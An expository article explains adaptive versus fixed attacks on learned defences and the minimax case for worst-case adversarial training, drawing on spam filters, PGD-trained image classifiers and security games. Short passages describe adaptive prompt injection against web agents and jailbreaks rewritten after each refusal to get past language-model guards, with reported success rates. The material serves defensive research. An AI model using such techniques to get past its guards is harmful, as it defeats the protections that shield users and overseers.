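# Adaptive and non-adaptive attacks on learned defences, and why defences are trained against the strongest attacks first

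## The difference between adaptive and non-adaptive attacks

A learned defence is a model, filter or policy whose protective behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. The most familiar example is the email spam filter. Its developers give a program thousands of messages that people have sorted into spam and legitimate mail, and the program calculates how strongly each word indicates one or the other. Other examples are image classifiers hardened against doctored pictures and language models trained to ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. A non-adaptive attacker plans everything in advance, while an adaptive attacker watches the system and reacts to it, or studies the defence and designs an attack around it. Many designers train against the strongest adaptive attack they can build, expecting the resulting defence to hold against weaker ones.

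*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) provides an early measurement of how much an attacker gains by adapting to a spam filter. It used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list had received. An ordinary filter scored each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in other mail, and blocked a message when the total passed a threshold. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. The researchers then used the filter's scores to choose up to 20 words to add to each spam message, starting with the strongest signs of legitimate mail. The filter now missed all 481. A revised filter, built to allow for this attack, missed 93.

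The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. Here it went from about 20% to 100% and back to 19%. Each rate describes a particular attack against a particular defence, so the ordinary filter has no single success rate.

It also depends on what the attacker was free to do. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without one, a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. In the spam experiment, the attacker wanted spam delivered, knew the filter completely, and could add words but not delete any. Bribing the mail administrator would also get spam delivered, but it would not be evidence against the filter because bribery is outside this threat model.

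A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker can typically only send inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places adaptive attacks under attacker knowledge, as attacks that take account of the protections in force. The word "adaptive" has another established use, which is easy to confuse with this one.

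### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A non-adaptive, or fixed, attack draws each action *a* from a distribution π(a) that does not depend on the system's state. A state-responsive attack follows a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action after the attacker has seen the current state *s*. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation for federated learning, in which many devices, some of which may be hostile, train a shared model by sending updates to a server. The state there is the shared model in the current round.

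*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", where the adversary uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the designers later change the defence, the attacker can design a new attack. By that standard, the revised spam filter's 93 misses are weaker evidence than they look, because the added words were chosen to beat the ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues then let both sides keep adapting, with the spammer working from an approximation of each new filter. When the spammer could only add words, the contest never settled. Words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and they then became signs of legitimate mail again.

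Either kind of adaptivity can occur without the other, as some invented spammers show:

| | Actions settled in advance | Each action chosen after seeing the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Built without knowledge of the defence** | A spammer mails one stock text to everybody. | A mailing program older than the filter slows down whenever the server starts rejecting messages. |
| **Built after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of it** | A spammer picks words by consulting the filter's scores, then mails the result unchanged. | A spammer knows the filter's scores and its sending limits, and picks the wording and timing of each message from the server's latest responses. |

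The meaning of "adaptive" tends to depend on the subject. Dalvi and colleagues describe classification as "stateless": the filter classifies each message separately, so a spammer has no changing state to watch, and "adaptive" can only sensibly mean defence-aware. Work on web agents, which are language models that operate a browser, often uses the word in the same way. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the non-adaptive attacker uses one default pop-up and landing page against every defence, while the adaptive attacker refines the page against each defence over up to 10 rounds. When a system runs through many steps, as in federated learning, writers often mean both things. The adaptive attacker of Li and colleagues reads the state every round and follows the policy that works best for the attacker against the defence actually in place.

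Some attacks are hard to classify. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an attacker who rewrites a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request, after every refusal. If the attacker rehearses on a private copy of the system and sends only the final version to the live one, the attack is only defence-aware. If every failed attempt goes to the live system, the refusals are part of the state and the attacker is responding to them. This matters in practice because a live system can count failures and lock the attacker out. In that work, a guard that kept a fixed attack's success rate near zero let the adapting attacker through in roughly one episode in three, but that figure does not separate the effect of knowing the defence from the effect of responding to live refusals.

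### What seeing the state is worth

An invented example isolates what an attacker gains by responding to the system's state. The system is equally likely to be relaxed or alert. The attacker can choose a large attack, which always succeeds when the system is relaxed and never when it is alert, or a small one, which succeeds 40% of the time in either state.

An attacker who must choose an attack in advance succeeds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50% of the time with the large attack and 40% with the small one. Choosing between them at random gives a success rate between those two, so the best fixed attack succeeds 50% of the time. An attacker who can see the state uses the large attack on a relaxed system and the small one on an alert system, and succeeds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the time. The extra 20 points all come from the alert half, where the fixed attacker's large attack always fails but the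 small one succeeds 40% of the time.

The gap depends on how uncertain the attacker is about the system's state. Let *q* be the chance that the system is relaxed. The best fixed attack then succeeds with probability max(q, 0.4), and the state-responsive attack with probability q + 0.4(1 − q). The difference peaks at 24 percentage points when q is 0.4 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1, because an attacker who already knows the state gains nothing by observing it. A predictable schedule removes the gap too. If the system is relaxed on even dates and alert on odd ones, an attacker who knows this can plan a month of attacks in advance and still succeed 70% of the time. The gap also disappears if the same action is best in both states. If the large attack worked half the time on an alert system, both attackers would always use it, and with q at 0.5 both would succeed 75% of the time.

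Seeing the state does not help an attacker who misunderstands the defence. An attacker who guesses that maximum force works best on an alert system and a light touch works best on a relaxed one succeeds 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 20% of the time. This is worse than either fixed attack, even though the attacker responds to the state at every step.

### A decision problem or a game

The defender's task changes character as well. Against a fixed attack, the attacker's actions are one more source of chance in the environment, much like the weather. Suppose that T(s′|s, a, d) is the probability that the system moves from state *s* to state *s′* when the attacker does *a* and the defender does *d*. Li and colleagues average the attacker out:

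T_fixed(s′|s, d) = Σₐ π(a) T(s′|s, a, d)

(The paper uses an integral because its actions are continuous.) The attacker no longer appears on the left-hand side. This leaves a Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting step by step under uncertainty, so the defender can look for the best policy with ordinary reinforcement learning.

An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to the defence, so the defender can't treat the attack as fixed. Let θ be the defence's settings and φ the attack's. For each θ, the attacker chooses a best response φ*(θ), the attack with the highest payoff for the attacker against that defence, and the defender's payoff is J(θ, φ*(θ)). Changing θ therefore affects J both directly and by changing the attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (here, the defender) commits to a strategy and a follower (the attacker) sees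 it and responds.

Strictly speaking, this is a game only because the attacker can respond to the designer's choices. If we replace π(a) in the sum above with a state-responsive policy π(a|s) and hold that policy fixed, the attacker still averages out. The relaxed-and-alert system shows what goes wrong when a designer overlooks the attacker's response. Suppose that alertness has no drawbacks and the designer can choose q. Against an attacker who always mounts the large attack, the success rate is q, so the designer keeps the system permanently alert and expects no attack to succeed. An attacker who notices the change switches to the small attack and succeeds 40% of the time.

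Dalvi and colleagues similarly point out that methods for retraining filters account for ordinary changes in mail over time, but not for spammers changing their messages in response to the filter.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second required that a cipher system not depend on secrecy and that the enemy be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, which users can change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, interprets the rules more broadly to mean that any secret is a potential source of breakage, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

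Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to learned defences with two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers pass both tests if the defender draws new ones for each input. A single random vector added to every output fails the second test, because an attacker can find the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

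A model's trained weights are poorly suited to the role of a secret key. Replacing them requires retraining, and Vassilev and colleagues list attacks that extract information about a model through queries. Researchers still differ on how much an attacker should be assumed to know. Carlini and colleagues confine their advice to attackers with full knowledge. Athalye and colleagues say any threat model should give the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* gives the attacker the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not the weights.

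Researchers also disagree about how much computing power to allow an attacker. Athalye and colleagues do not count a defence as more robust if it only makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, also give their attackers large budgets, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and because a day on a cluster of graphics processors is far less computation than breaking a good cipher would take. This approach seems right for testing a claim of robustness, but less obviously right for predicting what will happen in use, where expense does deter people. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, for example, the spammer leaves a message alone once disguising it costs more than delivery would earn.

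Under these assumptions, passing tests against fixed attacks is only weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues call passing them "necessary but not sufficient" and consider an evaluation that relies on them to be of very limited use. Existing attacks are tuned to existing defences, so a new defence may stop them for incidental reasons. Many attacks on image classifiers calculate which small pixel changes would increase the classifier's error the most. A defence can spoil that calculation without making any damaging image less damaging. Athalye and colleagues found this problem in most of the published defences they retested. A defender also has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one.

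A tester who uses varied attacks can still overestimate a defence's robustness by scoring each attack separately. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image succeeds on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the defence against the best attack for each image.

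Comparisons between fixed and adaptive results also need care. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants hostile instructions in material that a language model reads. Several defences that let through few attacks on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. But the fixed benchmark had 420 cases, while the adaptive test had 40, drawn from cases already known to be vulnerable, so the selection probably explains some of the gap.

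Real attackers are not always clever, and Dalvi and colleagues think it highly unrealistic to expect optimal play from spammers. Their revised filter blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. They credit this to the assumption that a spammer will rarely send a message undisguised. But that assumption could also lead the filter to let through a blatant advertisement from a spammer too lazy to disguise it.

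## The argument for training against the strongest attack

Let L(θ, φ) be the loss that a defence with settings θ suffers under an attack φ, for instance the share of attempts that succeed. Let A be the set of attacks that the designer wants to withstand. The most damaging attack in A then costs the defence

V(θ) = max_φ L(θ, φ), with φ ranging over A.

Worst-case training looks for the settings θ* that make V(θ) as small as possible. V(θ*) is the largest loss that any attack in A can cause, so every φ in A satisfies

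L(θ*, φ) ≤ V(θ*) = min_θ max_φ L(θ, φ).

By the definition of a maximum, the loss of any defence, including θ*, under an attack in A is at most its loss under the strongest attack in A. Training against the strongest attack lowers that maximum. If the strongest attack in A succeeds 30% of the time, a weaker attack in A succeeds at most 30% of the time. Li and colleagues give this as the usual reason for training against the worst case, and add that the resulting defence is a good starting point for adapting to unknown attacks.

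The bound on state-responsive attacks also applies to fixed ones. A fixed attack is a state-responsive policy π(a|s) that ignores the state, so that π(a|s) = π(a) for every *s*. Fixed attacks are therefore a subset of state-responsive ones, and the maximum over a subset can't exceed the maximum over the whole set. In the relaxed-and-alert example, the 70% ceiling on state-responsive attacks also covers fixed ones, but the 50% ceiling on fixed attacks doesn't limit an attacker who watches the system.

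The attacker's knowledge of the defence needs no separate treatment, because the maximum in V(θ) is taken after θ is fixed. V(θ) therefore already covers an attacker who knows everything about the defence. An attacker who knows less still uses some attack in A, perhaps a poor one.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in the form that most work on image classifiers now uses. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, and a set S of small pixel changes δ, they minimise

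E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where E is the average over images. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker may pick the worst change for each image separately. (They search for it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss.) If the average is close to zero, no allowed change can fool the classifier on more than a small share of images.

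### Why the defender moves first

In min_θ max_φ, the defender chooses and the attacker replies. Sniedovich, in *Wald's mighty maximin*, has a small table that shows why the order matters. Here are its payoffs to the first player, relabelled as defences and attacks, with larger numbers better for the defender:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | 2 | 3 |
| **Defence 2** | 4 | 1 |

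Defence 1 guarantees the defender at least 2 and defence 2 only 1, so a defender who moves first picks defence 1 and gets 2. If the attacker had to move first, the defender would answer attack 1 with defence 2 and get 4, or answer attack 2 with defence 1 and get 3. The attacker would therefore choose attack 2, leaving the defender with 3. Moving second never leaves a player worse off, so in terms of losses, min_θ max_φ L is always at least max_φ min_θ L. A designer who releases a trained model lets the attacker move second, and so can promise only 2 here.

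No pair of choices in this table is stable. Starting from defence 1 and attack 1, the defender would switch to defence 2, the attacker would then switch to attack 2, the defender would return to defence 1, and the attacker would return to attack 1. The spam contest in the previous section cycled in much the same way. Sniedovich points out that a worst-case rule doesn't need a stable pair, since the defender only has to choose the option with the best worst case.

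The defender can do better by randomising, provided that the attacker learns the odds but not the outcome. Using defence 1 three times in four gives an average of 2.5 against either attack. An attacker who moved first could also hold the defender to 2.5 by tossing a coin to choose the attack, so the order of moves no longer matters. Security planners rely on this kind of randomness. In the Stackelberg models behind systems such as ARMOR, at Los Angeles International Airport, the defender commits to a randomised allocation of resources (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Best Response*).

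The worst-case rule comes from statistics. In 1939 Abraham Wald suggested that a statistician who has no probabilities for the possible states of the world could reasonably choose the procedure whose greatest expected loss is smallest. By 1945, according to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Wald was describing the problem as a game against Nature. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), he proved under fairly weak assumptions that such solutions exist. Engineers and operations researchers later built robust optimisation on the same rule, seeking solutions that still work when a problem's parameters are uncertain. Sniedovich dates the idea to at least the 1960s and its rapid growth to the mid-1990s. Mądry and colleagues place their formula in this tradition and trace it back to Wald.

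The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1951 that Nature has no motive to harm anyone. Suppose one action yields 100 or 0, depending on the state of the world, and another yields 1 in either state. Under Wald's rule, we choose the sure 1. Arrow thought it unreasonable to give up a chance of 100 for so little, and noted that no amount of observation would change the choice. Wald had already granted that we can hardly say Nature wants to maximise our losses, but he defended acting as if it did.

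The objection is much weaker for learned defences because an attacker, unlike the weather, has a reason to look for the worst case. The more directly the attacker's interests oppose the defender's, the weaker the objection becomes.

### Four conditions

No training run computes V(θ*) exactly. The designer settles on a set A, finds some attack φ̂ in it, and measures the damage in a simulation or on test data. Suppose that φ̂ comes within ε of the most damaging attack in A on the finished defence, and that simulated and real losses differ by at most η for every attack in A. Then every φ in A satisfies

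L_real(θ, φ) ≤ L_sim(θ, φ̂) + ε + η.

The designer can measure only the first term on the right. The rest of the guarantee depends on four conditions: coverage, strength, fidelity and opposed goals.

Coverage means that the attack a defence meets in use belongs to A. Imagine a spam filter trained against every way of adding up to 20 words to a message, so that at most 10% of such spam gets through. A spammer then sends the advertisement as a picture, which the training did not cover. The filter finds no words to score, and all of the spam gets through. A claim that a defence will withstand "weaker" attacks therefore holds only for attacks in A, however weak the others look. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of pixel changes to capture images that look alike to a person, and acknowledge that better notions of similarity remain to be found. Li and colleagues assume that an attack missing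 from their training set will resemble one that is in it.

Strength means that training finds nearly the most damaging attack on the final defence. For example, suppose a building has two doors and one guard. Break-ins at an unwatched door succeed 90% of the time at the front and 60% at the back, while break-ins at a watched door succeed 10% of the time. Breaking in at the front is the strongest attack on the unguarded building, so a designer who trains only against that attack posts the guard there permanently. Break-ins at the front then succeed only 10% of the time, but a burglar who switches to the back door succeeds 60% of the time.

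The designer faced the strongest attack on the old defence, but a different attack was strongest once the defence changed. A designer who searches for the strongest attack again after every change will end up posting the guard at the front door on 8 nights in 13, chosen at random, which holds the attacker's success rate to about 41% at either door.

Surviving one strong attack therefore gives a lower bound on V(θ), since at least one attack does that well, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. Trying more attacks can raise the lower bound, but it becomes an upper bound only if the tests cover all of A or someone proves that no attack in A does better. Mądry and colleagues concede that we can never be certain a given attack finds the most damaging example. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) mentions the difficulty of learning an optimal attack as a reason to expect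 real attackers to fall short of the worst case. A designer who has to build the attacker for training faces the same difficulty.

Fidelity means that the training environment behaves like the system in use. Suppose the relaxed-and-alert system is relaxed 20% of the time in the simulator. The designer then calculates that state-responsive attacks succeed at most 52% of the time. If the real system is relaxed 60% of the time, the best such attack succeeds 76% of the time, and even an attacker who always mounts the large attack succeeds 60% of the time. The calculated ceiling is too low even though the designer considered the right attacks and found the best one. Li and colleagues face this problem because their server has no access to the private data on users' devices and has to train its defence on generated data.

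### Attackers with their own goals

Opposed goals means that what is best for the attacker is worst for the defender. If the training attacker maximises the defender's loss directly, as in the formula of Mądry and colleagues, this holds by construction, and the bound covers everybody who uses an attack in A for whatever reason. Other models give the attacker a separate reward and have it play its best response. Li and colleagues do this, and so they have to assume that the defender's reward is always a negative multiple of the attacker's plus a constant. (The assumption also lets them use a result like Danskin's theorem, which simplifies the calculation of how the worst-case loss changes with θ.)

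When the attacker's and defender's goals are not directly opposed, a less competent attacker can do more damage. Suppose a thief chooses between a payroll server and a medical archive. The server is worth 10 to the thief, and its owner would lose 5. The archive is worth 9 to the thief, and its owner would lose 50. A rational thief always takes the server, so the owner loses 5. If the thief picks the wrong target one time in five, the owner loses 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14 on average.

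Rahman and colleagues found the same effect in a more realistic security game. The defender decides how likely each of eight machines is to get a decoy, and the attacker sees those probabilities and chooses one machine to attack. The machines have real, published vulnerabilities, and the two sides value them differently. The attacker picks each target with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is the target's expected payoff to the attacker. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches a perfect best response. For each λ, the researchers calculated the best payoff that the defender could achieve:

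| Attacker | Defender's best payoff |
|---|---|
| Nearly random (λ = 0.1) | −47.34 |
| Moderately confused (λ = 0.5) | −51.19 |
| More accurate (λ = 2) | −49.88 |
| Perfect best-responder | −48.94 |

The moderately confused attacker did the most harm, even though the defender knew exactly how confused it was and planned for that. One likely reason is that the defender can steer a perfect best-responder towards a tolerable target more easily than a confused attacker. The difference in harm between the two attackers is only about 5%, but that is enough to violate the bound.

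A larger gap appeared in a 16-machine version. The best plan against a perfect attacker left that attacker indifferent between several targets, and the standard model assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses whichever target is best for the defender. Under an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the plan was predicted to yield −63.1 but yielded about −80 against attackers who did not choose that way. Under the newer system, the shortfall was only half a point.

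Other work on security games supports this. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, designed strategies for human opponents, who reason imperfectly and may see only part of what the defender does. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) considers an attacker who mixes a best response with a fixed strategy, and concludes that the standard defence does not suit this attacker. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) adds that a small change in what the attacker wants can lead the attacker to switch targets, abruptly changing the defender's payoff.

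A designer can restore the guarantee by taking the defender's largest loss over everything the attacker might plausibly do. For the owner of the two servers, this gives an upper limit of 50. The limit holds whether or not the thief is competent, but it is ten times the loss the competent thief would cause.

### What the bound costs

A defence with a low maximum loss isn't necessarily the best choice against any particular attack. Three invented defences illustrate this, with failure rates given in percent. Failures when there is no attack are ordinary mistakes, such as blocking legitimate mail.

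| Defence | No attack | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5 | 40 | 95 |
| Trained on the fixed attack | 6 | 10 | 80 |
| Worst-case trained | 15 | 18 | 30 |

The defences' worst failure rates are 95%, 80% and 30%, so a designer who follows Wald's rule chooses the worst-case trained defence. That defence fails 18% of the time under the fixed attack, which is within the 30% bound. But the defence trained on the fixed attack fails only 10% of the time under that attack, and when there is no attack, the worst-case trained defence makes three times as many mistakes as the untrained one.

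Average-case training weights each attack by how often the designer expects to meet it and minimises the average loss. Suppose 80% of inputs are harmless, 15% are fixed attacks and 5% are adaptive attacks. The worst-case trained defence fails on 0.8 × 15 + 0.15 × 18 + 0.05 × 30 = 16.2% of these inputs. A more hostile setting might have 20% harmless inputs, 30% fixed attacks and 50% adaptive attacks. The next table gives each defence's average in both settings and its largest regret. A defence's largest regret is the widest gap between its failure rate and that of the best available defence in any one column of the first table.

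| Defence | Worst rate | Largest regret | Average, mostly harmless | Average, mostly hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 95 | 65 | 14.75 | 60.5 |
| Trained on the fixed attack | 80 | 50 | 10.3 | 44.2 |
| Worst-case trained | 30 | 10 | 16.2 | 23.4 |

The defence trained against the worst case performs worst in the mostly harmless setting, below even no training, but best by a wide margin in the hostile setting. It starts to outperform the defence trained on the fixed attack once adaptive attacks make up about 15% of inputs, almost regardless of the mix of other inputs.

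### Averages and regrets

Averaging makes most sense when the designer knows how often each scenario occurs and those frequencies don't depend on the defence, as with accidental faults. Sniedovich gives an extreme case in which one option yields 3 in all ten scenarios, while three others yield about 450 on average but only 0, 1 or 2 at worst. Wald's rule selects the option that always yields 3. Few people would choose it unless they expected an opponent to pick the scenario.

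The main reply to averaging is that attackers choose which attack to use. Li and colleagues describe a natural design that includes every attack method reported so far and weights each by its past frequency. Those frequencies record what attackers did against earlier defences. Suppose the designer in the mostly harmless setting installs the defence trained on the fixed attack. Attackers find that the fixed attack works 10% of the time and the adaptive one 80%, so they all switch to the adaptive attack. The share of harmless inputs is still 80%, but the average failure rate rises from 10.3% to 20.8%. With the worst-case trained defence, the average failure rate after the same switch would have been 18%. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises earlier models of attackers on similar grounds, because they learn from past attacks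 without allowing for how attackers adapt to success and failure.

The reply is weaker where adapting an attack takes a lot of effort. Against the worst-case trained defence, switching from the fixed attack to the adaptive one raises the success rate from 18% to 30%, and some attackers may not bother to adapt for that gain.

Regret minimisation doesn't require any frequencies. For each attack, the designer compares a defence with the best available alternative:

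r(θ, φ) = L(θ, φ) − min_θ′ L(θ′, φ),

and then chooses the defence whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this in 1951. In the table above it leads to the same choice as Wald's rule, but the two can disagree sharply. Another of Sniedovich's examples concerns protecting a public facility from natural disasters. The highest level of protection costs $12 million in all five scenarios, damage included. Medium protection costs $3 million in three of them, $8 million in the fourth and $14 million in the worst. Wald's rule favours the highest level, although in the mildest scenario this costs $12 million more than doing nothing. Medium protection is never more than $3 million worse than the best choice, and the only other option that does as well on this measure is low protection.

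The regret rule is especially appealing when several people must decide together. Giocoli recounts that Savage defended it as a compromise that overrides nobody's opinion too badly. Suppose one member of a team believes the mostly harmless frequencies and another believes the hostile ones. If the team chooses the defence trained against the worst case, the first member loses 16.2 − 10.3 = 5.9 points by their own estimate. If it chooses the one trained on the fixed attack, the second loses 44.2 − 23.4 = 20.8 points by theirs.

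An attacker, however, wants to cause damage and has no particular interest in the defender's regret, so the answer to Arrow's objection doesn't carry over. Savage also complained that Wald's rule could lead people to ignore even extensive information, and *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) notes a later suggestion that the regret rule has the same flaw. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compared such rules by their axioms, and Sniedovich says that experts still disagree about which to use.

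Some designers combine the rules. In 1952, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed limiting how far the worst case may exceed the lowest one achievable, then choosing the option with the best average within that limit. If the facility's managers accepted a worst case of $14 million instead of $12 million, and considered the five scenarios equally likely, they would choose medium protection and cut the average cost from $12 million to $6.2 million. In the table of failure rates, this approach changes the choice only if the designer will tolerate a worst case of 80%.

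A defence can also be adjusted during use. Liu and colleagues argue that defences trained only for the worst case can be too cautious when attacks are weak or absent, and that real attacks are often weak because an attacker must first get past protected sensors. They measure regret, the gap between the defender's total reward over a series of encounters and that of the best single policy in hindsight. No efficient method can keep this regret low against every sequence of attacks, so their defender switches between a few policies prepared in advance.

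## Image classifiers trained on worst-case pixel changes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model give a wrong output. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Image classifiers are useful for examining the strength condition because the other three conditions hold almost automatically. The test attacks are held to the same limit as the training attacks, the attacker maximises the classifier's own loss, and there is no simulator that could be inaccurate.

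Most of the experiments use MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. The attacker may change every pixel, but only by a limited amount. On CIFAR-10, where each colour value runs from 0 to 255, the usual limit is 8 up or down, written as ε = 8/255. On MNIST, where values run from 0 to 1, the usual limit is 0.3. The allowed set S contains every change δ that moves no single value by more than ε.

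The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attacker alters each one. Images that it gets wrong without any alteration also count as failures.

### From one step to many

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the simplest of these attacks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, alters the image *x* in a single step:

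x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives how quickly the loss changes as each pixel value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, a change δ would raise it by Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for value *i*. Each term could contribute at most ε|gᵢ|, and FGSM reaches that maximum for every term at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so tiny contributions add up to a large increase in the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

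The loss of a real network curves, however, and the slope at the original image can be a poor guide to what happens 8 units away. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recalculates the slope after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value beyond the limit back to the limit. Suppose a colour value is 100 and the attacker may change it to anything from 92 to 108. PGD might start at a random value of 105 and, with steps of 2, raise it to 107 and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108. If changes to the other pixels mean that a lower value now does more damage, the next step lowers it to 106. FGSM would instead take a single step from 100 to either 92 or 108.

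Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. FGSM cut its accuracy to 32.7%, and 20 steps of PGD cut it to 3.5%.

### Training on the attack found

The training method of Mądry and colleagues puts PGD inside an ordinary training loop:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a random allowed change to each.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and run PGD on each image. They used 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST.
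3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels.
4. Go on to the next batch, and attack the network as it now stands.

The attacker thus adapts to every change in the defence. This makes training slow, because each step of PGD needs its own gradient calculation, and training with *N* steps takes roughly *N* times as long as ordinary training.

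Step 3 needs some justification. The designer wants to lower the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y), and a change in the weights can also change which δ is worst. Step 3 ignores this and treats δ as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives conditions under which that is harmless. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single change δ* is the worst, then

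∇φ(θ) = ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y).

A small adjustment to the weights also slightly shifts the worst pixel change, δ*. This shift barely affects the loss because δ* already maximises it, leaving only the direct effect of the weights. The designer can therefore find the worst image, treat it as an ordinary training image, and still move the weights in the direction that lowers the worst-case loss.

Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, because their loss functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on the observation that the loss under attack falls steadily during training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem inexactly. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023)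 uses a version of the theorem that allows for kinks but needs an optimal attack, and describes a case where a suboptimal attack yields a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

Even when an attack is optimal, training on it can raise the worst-case loss if another attack does equal damage. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from the theorem that training on any one of the worst changes lowers this loss, but Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose attacks A and B currently do equal damage, and moving two weights by *u* and *v* changes A's loss by 2u + v and B's by −u + v. Training on A alone moves the weights in proportion to (−2, −1), which lowers A's loss by 5 units but raises B's by 1, so the worst-case loss rises. Moving them by (0, −1) would have lowered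 both losses.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected method, but found that PGD training still does better on networks built from two very common components. They say current theory can't explain this result. The support for step 3 therefore comes mostly from experiments.

### How strong is PGD?

Mądry and colleagues also needed evidence that PGD finds changes nearly as harmful as the worst one. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, usually about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. They conjectured that no other first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find much worse changes, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all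 first-order attacks.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares robustness against gradient-based attacks to security in cryptography, which means safety from attackers with realistic computing power. The analogy is loose, since cryptographers at least reduce the safety of a cipher to a specific mathematical problem. Restarting projected gradient descent (PGD) from random points shows that the starting point matters little, but it can't rule out rare, much worse changes that PGD keeps missing.

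The next table gives the accuracy of their PGD-trained networks, in percent:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD as in training | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD aimed at a separately trained copy | 95.7 | 64.2 |

The weaker attacks did less damage, as the argument for worst-case training predicts. Accuracy also stayed the same or improved when the allowed change was smaller than the training limit. The CIFAR-10 column roughly indicates the size of ε in the strength condition, where ε is the shortfall of the training attack, not the pixel limit. A designer who relied on the 7-step training attack would have claimed 50.0% robust accuracy, but a 20-step attack reduced it to 45.8%.

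Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

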